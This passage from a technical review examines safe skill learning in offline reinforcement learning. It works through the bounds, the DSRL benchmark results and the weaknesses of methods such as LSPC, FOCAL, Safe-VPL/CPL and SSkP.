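with $\zeta=2$. The decoder stays frozen, but gradients pass through it, so the encoder can learn which $z$ makes the decoder reproduce well-rewarded recorded actions. A squashing function keeps each coordinate of $z$ within a fixed range.

This second loss does not include the costs. If speeding through the red light earns a high reward, the encoder is trained to reproduce it, and only the decoder and the limited range can prevent this. Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder can exploit inaccuracies in the decoder, and their experiments with $\lambda$ support this. A decoder trained with a smaller $\lambda$ was safe when they drew $z$ at random, but its costs rose, potentially beyond the limit, once an encoder searched it for reward. The same could happen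 with reusable skills, because a high-level policy also searches the decoder for reward.

They also reversed the roles on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, training the autoencoder for reward and the second encoder to reduce cost. With $z$ confined to a small range, the encoder had difficulty reducing costs. A wider range reduced costs somewhat, but it also lowered reward and increased the risk of out-of-distribution actions. So if safety matters most, it is better to train the decoder for safety, because training a later policy cannot undo it.

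### The bounds are too loose to use

Koirala and colleagues prove two bounds. Let $\pi$ be the learned policy, $\pi_s$ the safe policy that the autoencoder induces, and $\pi^*$ the best policy that satisfies the cost limit $\kappa$. They assume that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_s)\le\varepsilon_1$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)\le\varepsilon_2$. If rewards are at most $R_m$ and costs at most $C_m$ per step, then

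$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi}\le\frac{2R_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon_1}{2}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon_2}{2}}\Big),\qquad V_c^{\pi}-\kappa\le\frac{2C_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon_1}{2}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon_2}{2}}\Big).$$

The values are averages over starting states. The squared $1-\gamma$ comes from the argument that a small difference between two policies leads them into different states, where the differences accumulate.

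Suppose the maximum reward is 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and both divergences are 0.01, which would be a very close match. The bound on lost return is then $20{,}000\times(0.0707+0.0707)$, or about 2,828. This is uninformative because the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. The same holds for costs, since even a policy that breaks the constraint at every step has a discounted cost of only 100. To guarantee an excess cost of at most 1, both divergences would have to be about one billionth.

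The second assumption is also hard to accept. An optimal policy usually picks one action in most states, whereas $\pi_s$ spreads probability over many actions. In that case $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is infinite.

Two further theorems state that the lost return and the excess cost vanish as the dataset grows, and that in the worst case the data required rises with the inverse fourth power of the error allowed. Halving the error would then take 16 times as much data. The proof has two problems, so the case for LSPC depends on its experiments. The proof shows that a scaled sampling error approaches a normal distribution, but the next line has the same quantity going to zero, which doesn't follow. It also requires the learned policy to match the optimal one exactly on the recorded states, although training has no access to the optimal policy.

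### Separate objectives for feasible and infeasible states

FOCAL replaces the sum of future costs with the worst moment ahead, the quantity $V_h^*$ that decides whether a state is feasible. Keswani and colleagues set $h=-1$ for a state without cost and $h=25$ for a state with one. A network called the hazard critic, $Q_h(s,a)$, learns from the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big(h(s),V_h(s')\big).$$

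The choice of 25 determines how early the critic signals a coming violation. By this formula, a state $k$ steps before an unavoidable violation has the value $26\times0.99^k-1$, which is positive up to 324 steps before the violation. With 1 in place of 25, it would be positive only up to 68 steps before. Episodes in the driving simulator last at most 1,000 steps.

Training then treats two groups of transitions differently. If $V_h(s)$ and $Q_h(s,a)$ are both at most zero, the transition counts as feasible, and if both are positive, as infeasible. With $\hat a$ for the action that the autoencoder reconstructs, the losses are

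$$\text{feasible: }\;\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a),\qquad\text{infeasible: }\;\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a),$$

plus the usual divergence term. In a feasible state the agent should earn reward, and in an infeasible one it should limit the damage. Each transition uses the gradient of only one critic, so nobody has to decide how much reward a unit of danger is worth.

FOCAL's losses use the slope of the critic to move the recorded action, whereas LSPC uses the critic to decide how much to copy each recorded action. Suppose the recorded steering angle is 3 degrees, the estimated reward rises by 0.4 per degree, and $\lambda_r=1$. The feasible loss is smallest at $\hat a=a+\tfrac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla Q_r$, which is 3.2 degrees. Keswani and colleagues prove that this shift is at most $\lambda_r L_r/2$, and that the hazard value at the new action is at most $\lambda_r L_r L_h/2$,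 where $L_r$ and $L_h$ limit how steeply the two critics change with the action. The second limit is above zero, so the training target can end up slightly on the unsafe side of the boundary.

FOCAL leaves out two kinds of transition. In the first, the critics' estimates contradict each other, because they classify the state as infeasible but the action as feasible. These transitions made up less than 5% of the training data on the one task where Keswani and colleagues measured them. In the second, the action is unsafe but the state is feasible. These are the avoidable mistakes that an agent most needs to learn not to make, but the decoder gets no training against them, just like PARROT when Slack and colleagues trained it only on safe steps.

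The protection comes at run time, when FOCAL decodes 16 candidate actions, sampling $z$ closer to the centre if a violation seems near. It discards the candidates that the hazard critic rates as infeasible and executes the most rewarding of the rest. If none is left, it executes the one with the lowest hazard value. The critic is far from reliable, though. On three tasks, it rated the executed action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps where a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode. Later actions may have caused some of these violations.

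In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make more use of harmful examples. They score each recorded action by the largest discounted cost in the steps that follow it, and use the scores to train an autoencoder and a safety classifier. The autoencoder generates further actions, some deliberately perturbed, and the classifier picks out those that are unsafe or out of distribution. Training then lowers the reward critic's estimates for these actions and raises the cost critic's. However, a sound action gets a bad score if the recorded driver made a mistake shortly afterwards.

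### Why exponential weights magnify errors

Keswani and colleagues chose slopes over weights because critics make errors, and exponential weights magnify those errors. Suppose the critic's error $\epsilon$ for an action is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. With LSPC's exponent, the computed weight is the correct weight times $e^{\lambda\epsilon}$, which has mean $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ and variance $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2}(e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2}-1)$.

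The errors average zero, but for $\lambda=2$ and $\sigma=0.5$ the weight is on average 65% too large, and its standard deviation is 2.2 times the correct weight. Doubling $\sigma$ to 1 raises the average to 7.4 times the correct weight and the standard deviation to 54 times. A few transitions whose errors happen to inflate their weights then dominate training. For FOCAL, the theorem bounds the variance of the update by a constant times the variance of the critic's error, so doubling $\sigma$ only doubles the bound on the standard deviation.

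The theorem doesn't show that FOCAL's updates are less noisy at any particular level of error, because its constant depends on the network and can be large. It also assumes uncapped weights, whereas LSPC caps them at 200. An action reaches the cap when its estimated cost is about 2.65 units below the state's, and better actions get no extra weight. Keswani and colleagues therefore also tested the effect directly by using capped weights in FOCAL on two tasks. Costs then fluctuated more during training and exceeded the limit several times, while the original FOCAL stayed below it.

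### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Both groups used DSRL, a public collection of recordings from three sets of simulated tasks. Safety Gymnasium has cars that must avoid hazards and robots with a speed limit. Bullet Safety Gym has balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots that must stay in a safe region or below a speed limit. In MetaDrive, a car incurs costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Reward is scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns for the task. Cost is the total for an episode divided by a limit. A policy counts as safe if its average cost is at most 1, so it can still exceed the limit in some episodes.

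The two papers use different limits. Koirala and colleagues average over three: 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two. Keswani and colleagues use a single limit of 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 for the others. They also omit two of the eleven Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which a car pushes an object. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a limit of 5 for the Bullet tasks.

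Using their own cost limits, Koirala and colleagues report average costs of 0.27 on Safety Gymnasium, 0.20 on Bullet and 0.29 on MetaDrive for the reward-seeking version of LSPC. When Keswani and colleagues reran LSPC, they got 1.29, 0.32 and 1.22. They report 0.39, 0.17 and 0.70 for FOCAL.

LSPC doesn't take the cost limit as an input, so it behaves the same at every limit and its results are easy to convert. Dividing an episode cost of $C$ by the limit gives an average of $C/17.1$ over the limits 10, 20 and 40, but $C/5$ at the limit of 5, which is 3.43 times as much. The same factor applies to Safety Gymnasium. The table lists reward, then the undivided cost per episode. Its Safety Gymnasium column covers only the nine tasks that both papers report.

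| | Safety Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC, as published | 0.47; 7.7 | 0.54; 3.5 | 0.72; 5.0 |
| LSPC, rerun alongside FOCAL | 0.49; 12.9 | 0.43; 1.6 | 0.59; 6.1 |
| FOCAL | 0.47; 3.9 | 0.54; 0.8 | 0.35; 3.5 |
| Limit used for FOCAL | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The tighter limit explains most of the difference between 0.29 and 1.22 on MetaDrive, since the published result converts to 0.99. It explains less on Safety Gymnasium, where the published costs convert to 0.77 and the rerun gives 1.29. Nearly two thirds of that remaining gap comes from one task, CarButton1, where the rerun's cost is nine times the published one.

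LSPC did much worse in a second rerun, by Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) in *Beyond Hard Constraints*. Even under LSPC's own looser limits, its average cost was 1.10 on 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, 1.01 on Bullet and 1.24 on MetaDrive. Ten of the 21 tasks are not in LSPC's paper, but the Bullet and MetaDrive tasks are the same. The MetaDrive figure equals a cost of 21 per episode, four times the published one. According to Brahmanage and Kumar, LSPC's original training had access to the simulator, which offline methods are not supposed to need, whereas they evaluated the final policy. Simulator access would help in choosing when to stop training, which may explain part of the gap. But the two reruns also disagree. On Bullet, one implies a cost of 17 per episode and the other 1.6. It is therefore unclear how safe LSPC is.

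FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks, while LSPC, rerun for the same comparison, did so on 15. FISOR, an earlier method that combines a hazard critic with a diffusion model, also stayed within the limit on all 26. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on Safety Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet (0.54 against 0.39). On MetaDrive it earned about the same reward (0.35 against 0.36), but its cost was nearly three times as high. FOCAL runs much faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking robot, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

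In driving, FOCAL trades reward for safety, since LSPC earned a reward of 0.59 in the same comparison. If the published LSPC figures are right, LSPC earns twice FOCAL's reward and still averages just under the strict limit, though it exceeds that limit on some of the easy roads.

An agent can also meet a cost limit without a latent space. Brahmanage and Kumar's method uses no generative model and gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input. At LSPC's looser limits, their method had average costs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81 on the three sets of tasks, with rewards of 0.38, 0.58 and 0.69. They also trained both methods on about 100,000 recorded ship voyages in the Singapore Strait and tested them in a simulator. LSPC came into close quarters with other ships less often than their method did (a rate of 0.17 against 0.26), but it succeeded in 23% of voyages, compared with 88% for theirs.

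## Learning safe skills from human comparisons

SAFER, LSPC and FOCAL need recordings in which somebody has marked the violations or given each step a cost. These labels are often missing, but people can still watch two recordings and say which one they prefer. A preference gives less information than a label because it doesn't show whether either recording is safe. A rater may prefer a near miss to a crash, or choose between two safe drives as a matter of taste. Lin and Brown therefore use many raters and assume that the raters have different goals but all dislike harm.

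### Three raters and one rule

In their model, the reward behind rater $h$'s answers has two parts:

$$r_h(s,a)=r_{\text{user},h}(s,a)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a).$$

The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Adding up $r_h$ over a recorded segment $\tau$ gives the rater's utility $u_h(\tau)$. The rater then prefers the first of two segments with probability

$$P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\frac{e^{u_h(\tau^1)}}{e^{u_h(\tau^1)}+e^{u_h(\tau^2)}},$$

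which is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard choice for learning from comparisons.

Suppose three raters compare drives along the same street. Rater A prefers to go at 20 km/h, B at 40 and C at 60. Each subtracts one point for every 10 km/h above or below their preferred speed, and 10 points for a collision.

The simplest approach is to fit a single reward to everybody's comparisons. With unlimited data, this pooled reward ranks segments by Borda count, which is the average share of all segments that a segment beats. A tie, or a segment's comparison with itself, counts as half. The last two columns give the Borda count when the raters contribute equally and when A contributes ten times as many comparisons as B or C.

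| Drive | A | B | C | Pooled, equal shares | Pooled, mostly A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h, no collision | 0 | −2 | −4 | 72% | 87% |
| 40 km/h, no collision | −2 | 0 | −2 | 81% | 76% |
| 60 km/h, no collision | −4 | −2 | 0 | 72% | 62% |
| 20 km/h, collision | −10 | −12 | −14 | 22% | 37% |
| 40 km/h, collision | −12 | −10 | −12 | 31% | 26% |
| 60 km/h, collision | −14 | −12 | −10 | 22% | 12% |

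The pooled reward captures the shared rule, since it puts every safe drive above every collision. But it also includes a preferred speed, which can interfere with a new task such as driving at 60 km/h. Engineers would have to combine it with the new task's reward as $(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}}+\omega\,\hat r$. If $\omega$ is small, the new reward can outweigh the rule against collisions, and if it is large, the car slows down towards the speed A prefers. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the pooled ranking is exactly that group's ranking, as is already the case in the last column.

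### One latent vector per rater

Instead of combining rewards, they learn a skill for each kind of rater and let the agent choose among the skills. The raters' goals are unknown, so an encoder has to infer them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed the encoder for a different purpose, which was to adapt a system to each user. It reads a set $S_h$ of comparisons made by one rater and returns a distribution over a latent vector $z$. A reward network $r_\phi(s,a,z)$ then has to predict the same rater's answers. Training maximises

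$$\mathbb{E}_{S_h}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\psi(z\mid S_h)}\sum_{(\tau^1,\tau^2,y)\in S_h}\log P_\phi(y\mid\tau^1,\tau^2,z)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z\mid S_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ records which segment the rater preferred and $P_\phi$ is the Bradley-Terry formula with $r_\phi$ as the reward.

The method separates out $r_{\text{share}}$ indirectly, without calculating it, because the divergence term penalises information in $z$. The reward network can store a rule that holds for every rater in its weights, where the rule incurs no divergence penalty and applies at every $z$. The vector therefore only needs to represent what differs between raters. In the example, this is the desired speed, while a collision lowers the reward whatever speed the rater prefers.

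Lin and Brown use four coordinates for $z$ and train the skill decoder $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,z)$ in two ways. Safe-VPL runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the recordings with $r_\phi$ as the reward. Safe-CPL replaces the summed reward in the comparison formula with the discounted, scaled log-probabilities that the decoder gives to a segment's actions, so the decoder learns directly to make the actions in preferred segments more likely. Training the encoder and decoder together was unstable, so Lin and Brown first train the encoder with a reward network, then discard that network and train the decoder with the encoder fixed.

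The encoder needs data on which comparisons came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues consider this easy to collect when people answer in batches. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) object in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that real datasets are often anonymous, and propose a method that works without this information.

The networks may also collapse, meaning that they learn to ignore $z$. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in language models trained with Poddar and colleagues' method. They reversed all of a user's answers and ran the encoder again. A working encoder returned roughly the mirror image of the original mean, while a collapsed one returned the same distribution as before. Kalra and colleagues also observed collapse in simulated control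 tasks when the state space was large and the tasks were long. A collapsed model amounts to the single pooled reward, so it would keep a rule that everybody shares but give the agent only one skill.

### Composing the skills on a new task

On the new task, the high-level policy $z=\pi_h(s)$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)+\beta\log p(z)\big],\qquad a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,z).$$

$Q$ estimates the future reward of the new task, and this reward does not account for safety. The second term keeps $z$ near the centre of the latent space, where training placed the raters. If the agent learns the new task only from recordings, another term keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. The policy can choose a new $z$ at every step, so it can drive at 50 km/h by picking a vector between B's and C's or by alternating between the two.

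Lin and Brown prove that no such combination breaks the safety constraint if every skill is optimal for its own reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a penalty $K$ greater than $2L\max|r_{\text{user}}|$, where $L$ is the number of steps in a segment. With a penalty this large, no gain in task reward can make up for even one unsafe step.

Their experiments do not meet this condition. In a task called Run, a ball has to roll at a target speed between two walls that it can pass through but shouldn't. The task reward is at most 1 per step and segments last 64 steps, so $K$ would have to exceed 128, but it was 10. Larger penalties had hampered the agents that produced the recordings. For a rater who wants a speed of 5, a segment at that speed with one step beyond a wall scores $64-10=54$, while a safe segment at a standstill scores about 5, so the rater prefers the violation. The skills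 still turned out safe in Run, probably because crossing a wall gains a rater nothing, so the best behaviour for each rater is safe even though some individual answers favour an unsafe segment.

### Results with simulated raters

All the preferences came from formulas rather than people. Lin and Brown adapted six tasks from Bullet Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium, in which the agent controls a ball or a robot that walks, swims or runs. They trained agents with and without the safety penalty, pooled the recordings, and used two or four reward functions per task to label which segment in each pair was preferred. In Reach, for example, each reward function favoured moving the ball to a different corner of a square, and the new tasks were to reach other points.

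The table shows averages over the six tasks, with three training runs each and no new interaction with the simulator. A reward of 0 corresponds to random actions, and a reward of 1 corresponds to the oracle, an agent trained with the true safety costs. A cost of 1 corresponds to an agent trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Information about safety | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True costs | 1.00 | 0.01 |
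| Task reward alone | None | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Safety-only comparisons | Comparisons based on safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Pooled reward, $\omega=0.5$ | Mixed comparisons | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | Mixed comparisons | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | Mixed comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

At ICML, Lin and Brown summarised this as a reduction in cost of about 97%. Results were similar when the agent could practise in the simulator. The comparison with safety-only preferences shows that mixing safety with taste lowers the reward by about a tenth.

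Results on Reach were weaker than the average. Safe-VPL still had 17% of the cost of the agent trained on task reward alone, and Safe-CPL had 7%. Reach is the only one of the six tasks that places its dangerous areas at random in every episode. In the others, the danger is a fixed wall or speed limit, which is easier to build into a skill. HalfCheetah, the running robot, provides little evidence about transfer, because its new tasks were to run in the same two directions that the raters had wanted.

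The advantage over pooling is clearest when one simulated rater dominates the data. With ten times as many comparisons from one rater, Safe-VPL's average reward fell from 0.94 to 0.92 and its cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03. For the pooled reward, averaged over ten values of $\omega$, the reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and the cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. These averages include poor values of $\omega$, but engineers have little information for choosing a good one without a safety signal on the new task. Safe-CPL was less robust on HalfCheetah, where its cost rose from 0.03 to 0.14.

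In the main tests, every simulated rater labelled the same pairs of segments, which would be unusual for a real crowd. When each rater labelled different pairs, with the total unchanged, Safe-VPL's cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03, while Safe-CPL's rose fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10, which Lin and Brown call a slight degradation.

Flipping some of the answers at random, using fewer comparisons, and giving the encoder fewer comparisons per rater also harmed safety more than task performance. An engineer who watched only the task reward would have noticed little. Relative answers can mislead the encoder when it has few comparisons per rater. If a small set pairs one unsafe segment with a worse one, the encoder may treat the less unsafe segment as something the rater wants. A larger set is more likely to compare that segment with a safe one as well.

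A small text experiment used one prompt about pets and replies about three kinds of animal, some with harmful text added. The two simulated users ranked the animals differently, but both rejected harmful replies. On new rankings, an agent trained on task reward alone scored 0.95 and chose a harmful reply 24% of the time. With the learned skills, it scored 0.75 and never chose a harmful reply. Half of the test pairs contained a harmful reply. If that reply was ranked higher in half of those pairs, 0.75 is the highest score a perfectly safe agent could get.

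### When the shared preference is not about safety

The training loss has no safety term, so any preference that all raters share affects the skills in the same way, whether it is a dislike of collisions or of unpaved roads. If A, B and C all live in a city and mark down every drive on gravel, the skills will avoid gravel, and the car may be unable to deliver a parcel to a farm. Lin and Brown acknowledge that the split into individual and shared reward is not unique, and that new tasks must share the raters' implicit objectives.

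The Run experiment contains an unintended example. One simulated rater's target is for the ball to stand still and the other's is for it to roll forward at a speed of 5, so both rank rolling backwards below standing still. The skills have probably lost the ability to roll backwards, but the new tasks only used target speeds between 0 and 5, so the results could not show this.

An experiment with another method shows directly that a harmless preference can shape skills. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) trained an agent to move around a circular room while a simulated person preferred paths leading north-east. The skills it learned covered only the north-east of the room. An agent restricted to them would have trouble reaching a goal in the south-west, even though nothing there is dangerous.

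### When only one rater notices the hazard

Now suppose a car can either pass a cyclist quickly, leaving half a metre between them, or wait, and only C recognises the danger. If A and B slightly prefer the quick pass and always choose it, two thirds of the answers favour it. A pooled reward fitted to this pair scores the quick pass higher than waiting by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. C may object far more strongly than A and B prefer the quick pass, but a comparison records only which option each person chose. Poddar and colleagues cite this as a known failure of pooled rewards.

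If A and B are indifferent and answer at random, only a third of the answers favour the quick pass, and its pooled reward is 0.69 lower than the reward for waiting. Pooling preserves C's warning in this case, but learning separate skills can lose it, because nothing trains A's and B's skills to wait as C's does. If the new task rewards speed, the high-level policy will learn to use A's or B's skill.

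Lin and Brown reach a similar conclusion for raters who agree on what is costly but tolerate different total costs $\zeta_h$. In that case, they can hope to guarantee only $\max_h\zeta_h$, the limit of the most permissive rater. Adding careful raters does not lower this maximum, and a single careless one can raise it. The agent can exceed even this limit if it switches skills at every step. Suppose one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and another incurs a cost of 1 at the second. Each stays within a limit of 1, but an agent that uses the first skill and then the second incurs a total cost of 2. Holding each skill for longer prevents this but makes the agent less flexible.

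With explicit violation labels, C could mark the close pass as unsafe for every skill. Comparisons offer no such veto.

### Asking while the skills are forming

Hussonnois and colleagues ask for preferences while the agent is still discovering its skills, so the comparisons are not limited to behaviour in a fixed set of recordings. The agent tries out behaviour in a simulator, and at intervals a person compares pairs of segments from its recent attempts. Training maximises $\alpha\,r^{\text{Ha}}+r^{\text{DSD}}$, where $r^{\text{Ha}}$ is a reward fitted to the comparisons and $r^{\text{DSD}}$ rewards each skill for travelling far in a direction set by its latent vector. An earlier version, *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023), used comparisons only to find desirable regions, so the agent could still reach a good region by a bad route.

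In the circular room, which has four hazardous areas, a high-level policy learned to reach random goals without any information about the hazards. It reached 98.5% of the goals at an average cost of 6.7 with skills learned from simulated preferences, compared with 99.5% at a cost of 12.0 with skills learned without them. Preferences thus reduced the cost by about 44%, compared with about 97% for Lin and Brown, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. One likely reason for the smaller reduction is that the two rewards are simply added, so a skill can make up for crossing a hazard by travelling further. Another method, which put the preferences first and variety second, had a cost of 3.9 but reached only 69% of the goals.

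Hussonnois and colleagues also ran a test with human preferences, although the only raters were the researchers themselves. They made 1,400 comparisons in an hour by looking at pictures of paths, then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to label the agent's queries. The results were close to those with simulated preferences. At the same speed, people would need 114 to 229 hours to make the 160,000 to 320,000 comparisons that Lin and Brown generated for each task, and judging a walking robot's movements would probably take longer than judging pictures of paths.

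Asking people for comparisons during training can reveal dangers that nobody had foreseen, but only after the agent has behaved dangerously. In the circular room, the agent explored for 30,000 steps before the first question.

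## Predicting the risk of a skill before it is executed

The methods so far try to make the skills themselves safe. Zhang and Guo's Safe Skill Planning (SSkP) instead trains SPiRL's encoder, decoder and skill prior on the offline data without using the safety labels, so the latent space includes any harmful behaviour in the data. SSkP uses the labels to train a separate risk predictor, $P_\zeta(c=1\mid s,z)$, for skill $z$ in state $s$. Before acting, the agent searches for a skill with a low predicted risk.

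A long stride may be harmless for a robot that stands upright but topple one that is already leaning. Because the predictor also receives the state, it can assign the same stride a different risk in each case.

### Risky pairs and unlabelled pairs

Each skill is a sequence of 10 actions, which the encoder compresses into ten numbers. In SSkP, Zhang and Guo pair every recorded state with a skill. If a violation follows within the next 10 steps of the recording, they label the pair positive, meaning risky. They treat all other pairs as unlabelled rather than safe, because a robot that falls 12 steps later may already have been unable to avoid the fall. SSkP's labels therefore cover up to 10 steps before a violation, whereas SAFER's mark only the moment of contact.

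Zhang and Guo draw the skill in each pair from the skill prior, so it usually differs from the one in the recording. They do this because a recording stops at a violation, which leaves fewer than 10 actions to encode for the last few states before it, but they apply it to every state. This limits what the predictor can learn offline. Suppose a hopping robot leans forward in two recordings, then recovers with a short hop in one and falls after a long hop in the other. The prior's only input is the leaning state, so it may well pair the short hop with the fall. From such pairs the predictor can learn that leaning is risky, but not which hop is riskier. It may still learn something about skills indirectly, since a skill that the prior produces mostly in dangerous states will tend to score badly in other states too. Direct evidence about skills comes only from practice on the new task.

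### Training without confirmed safe examples

An ordinary classifier needs examples of both classes. Positive-unlabelled learning gets by with examples of one class and an unsorted mixture of the two. Let $D_p$ be the positive pairs, $D_u$ the unlabelled ones, and $\lambda$ the class prior, which is the share of positives in the whole population. Two average losses measure the predictor's errors:

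$$L^1(D)=-\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log P_\zeta(c=1\mid s,z)\big],\qquad L^0(D)=-\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\big(1-P_\zeta(c=1\mid s,z)\big)\big].$$

$L^1$ is small if the predictor classifies the examples as risky, and $L^0$ is small if it classifies them as safe. If a share $\lambda$ of the mixture $D_u$ is positive, $L^0(D_u)$ is $\lambda$ times the average of $L^0$ on the positives $D_p$ plus $1-\lambda$ times its average on the safe pairs. The safe pairs' contribution is therefore $L^0(D_u)-\lambda L^0(D_p)$, which can be computed without any confirmed safe pairs.

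Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, found that a flexible network can push this difference below zero, although a real loss on safe examples can't be negative. When they trained such a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, its training loss kept falling while its loss on new digits rose. Their remedy is to stop the difference at zero, and Zhang and Guo adopt it:

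$$L=\lambda L^1(D_p)+\max\big(0,\;L^0(D_u)-\lambda L^0(D_p)\big).$$

For a class prior of 0.1 and an unlabelled loss of 0.20, the table shows what happens if the predictor becomes more confident about the positives while everything else stays the same.

| Predicted risk of the positives | $\lambda L^1(D_p)$ | $L^0(D_u)-\lambda L^0(D_p)$ | Loss without the floor | Loss with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
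| 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | −0.100 | −0.094 | 0.005 |

Without the floor, raising the predicted risk from 0.95 to 0.999 would lower the loss by another 0.40, so training would reward extreme confidence about the few violations in the data. With the floor, the second term stops lowering the loss once the predicted risk passes about 0.86, and only the small first term still pushes the predicted risk upwards. If the difference is negative in a batch of examples, Kiryo and colleagues' own algorithm also adjusts the network to raise the difference again.

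The rearrangement assumes that the unlabelled data still contain positives at their natural rate. Zhang and Guo violate this assumption by moving every pair that precedes a recorded violation out of the unlabelled set, so the formula subtracts positives that are no longer there. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that this biases the loss, and they derive corrected weights. If a random half of all risky pairs are labelled, the difference should be $0.95\,L^0(D_u)-0.05\,L^0(D_p)$. In the second row of the table this equals 0.040 instead of −0.100, so the floor would not apply yet.

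The bias probably does little harm to SSkP, which uses only the order of the skills by predicted risk. If we ignore the floor, the ideal predictor under the uncorrected loss gives 47.5% for a true risk of 40% and 1.9% for a true risk of 2%, but it keeps the skills in the same order. The bias would affect a method that rejected every skill above a fixed risk more.

### The search over skills

The agent chooses each skill as follows:

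1. It draws 512 skills from the high-level policy and fits a normal distribution to them, with a separate mean and variance for each of the ten coordinates.
2. It draws 512 skills from this distribution, and the risk predictor scores each one in the current state.
3. It keeps the 64 skills with the lowest predicted risk and fits the distribution again to these.
4. After six rounds of steps 2 and 3, it draws one skill from the final distribution, and the decoder turns it into 10 actions.

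This is the cross-entropy method, a standard way to minimise a function without using its slope. It takes 3,072 evaluations of the predictor to choose each skill, which is practical because the predictor is a small network and the agent chooses only once every 10 steps.

These rounds don't use reward. Reward affects the choice only through the high-level policy, which supplies the starting distribution, so it matters how far the search can move from that distribution. Suppose the predicted risk falls steadily in one direction, to which all ten coordinates contribute equally. Of 512 draws from the policy, the one with the lowest predicted risk would lie about 3 standard deviations from the policy's mean in that direction. Six rounds of search would move the mean by about 8.9 standard deviations, because fitting each coordinate separately barely narrows the distribution in that direction. The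 policy would practically never propose a skill that far from its mean. A real predictor isn't this simple, and the search settles once it finds a region of low predicted risk, but nothing in the procedure keeps it near the skills the policy prefers.

Zhang and Guo recorded the predicted risk during the search. It levelled out at a low value within four rounds for two of their simulated robots, took longer to do so for a third, and fell substantially for the fourth. The search therefore minimises predicted risk, as intended. Whether this reduces violations depends on the predictor being right about the skills that the search finds.

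The earlier *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation after a single action. A second policy, trained to reduce the risk, acts instead only when the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. SSkP, which has no threshold or second policy, runs its search before every skill, even when the policy's first proposal would have been harmless.

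### Learning from violations on the new task

During practice, the agent adds new pairs to the predictor's training data. If a skill ends in a violation, the agent adds the pairs from that stretch to the positive set, and otherwise to the unlabelled set. A full stretch of 10 steps supplies 10 pairs, but only the first contains the skill the agent executed. For the later states, Zhang and Guo again draw skills from the prior, so about a tenth of the new data directly connects a skill with its outcome.

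The labels can also mark the wrong skill as risky. Suppose a robot loses its balance near the end of one skill and hits the ground two steps into the next. The second skill becomes a positive example, while the first, which caused the fall, goes into the unlabelled set. An ordinary classifier would learn that the first skill was safe. Positive-unlabelled learning at least allows for some unlabelled pairs being risky.

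After each episode, training updates the predictor on both old and new pairs, then updates the high-level policy with SPiRL's version of soft actor-critic, which keeps the policy close to the skill prior. The policy learns from the skill selected by the search rather than the one it first proposed. Recovery RL instead stores the proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action, because its task policy might otherwise keep proposing the same unsafe action without getting any feedback on it.

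### Results on four simulated robots

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on a four-legged robot (Ant), a two-legged runner (Cheetah), a one-legged hopper (Hopper) and a humanoid. The tasks come from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022). The robot earns reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large actions. A violation occurs when it falls over or, for Cheetah, when its head touches the ground. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward would not encode safety. The reward still encodes safety to some extent, because a violation ends the episode and the robot can then earn no more reward.

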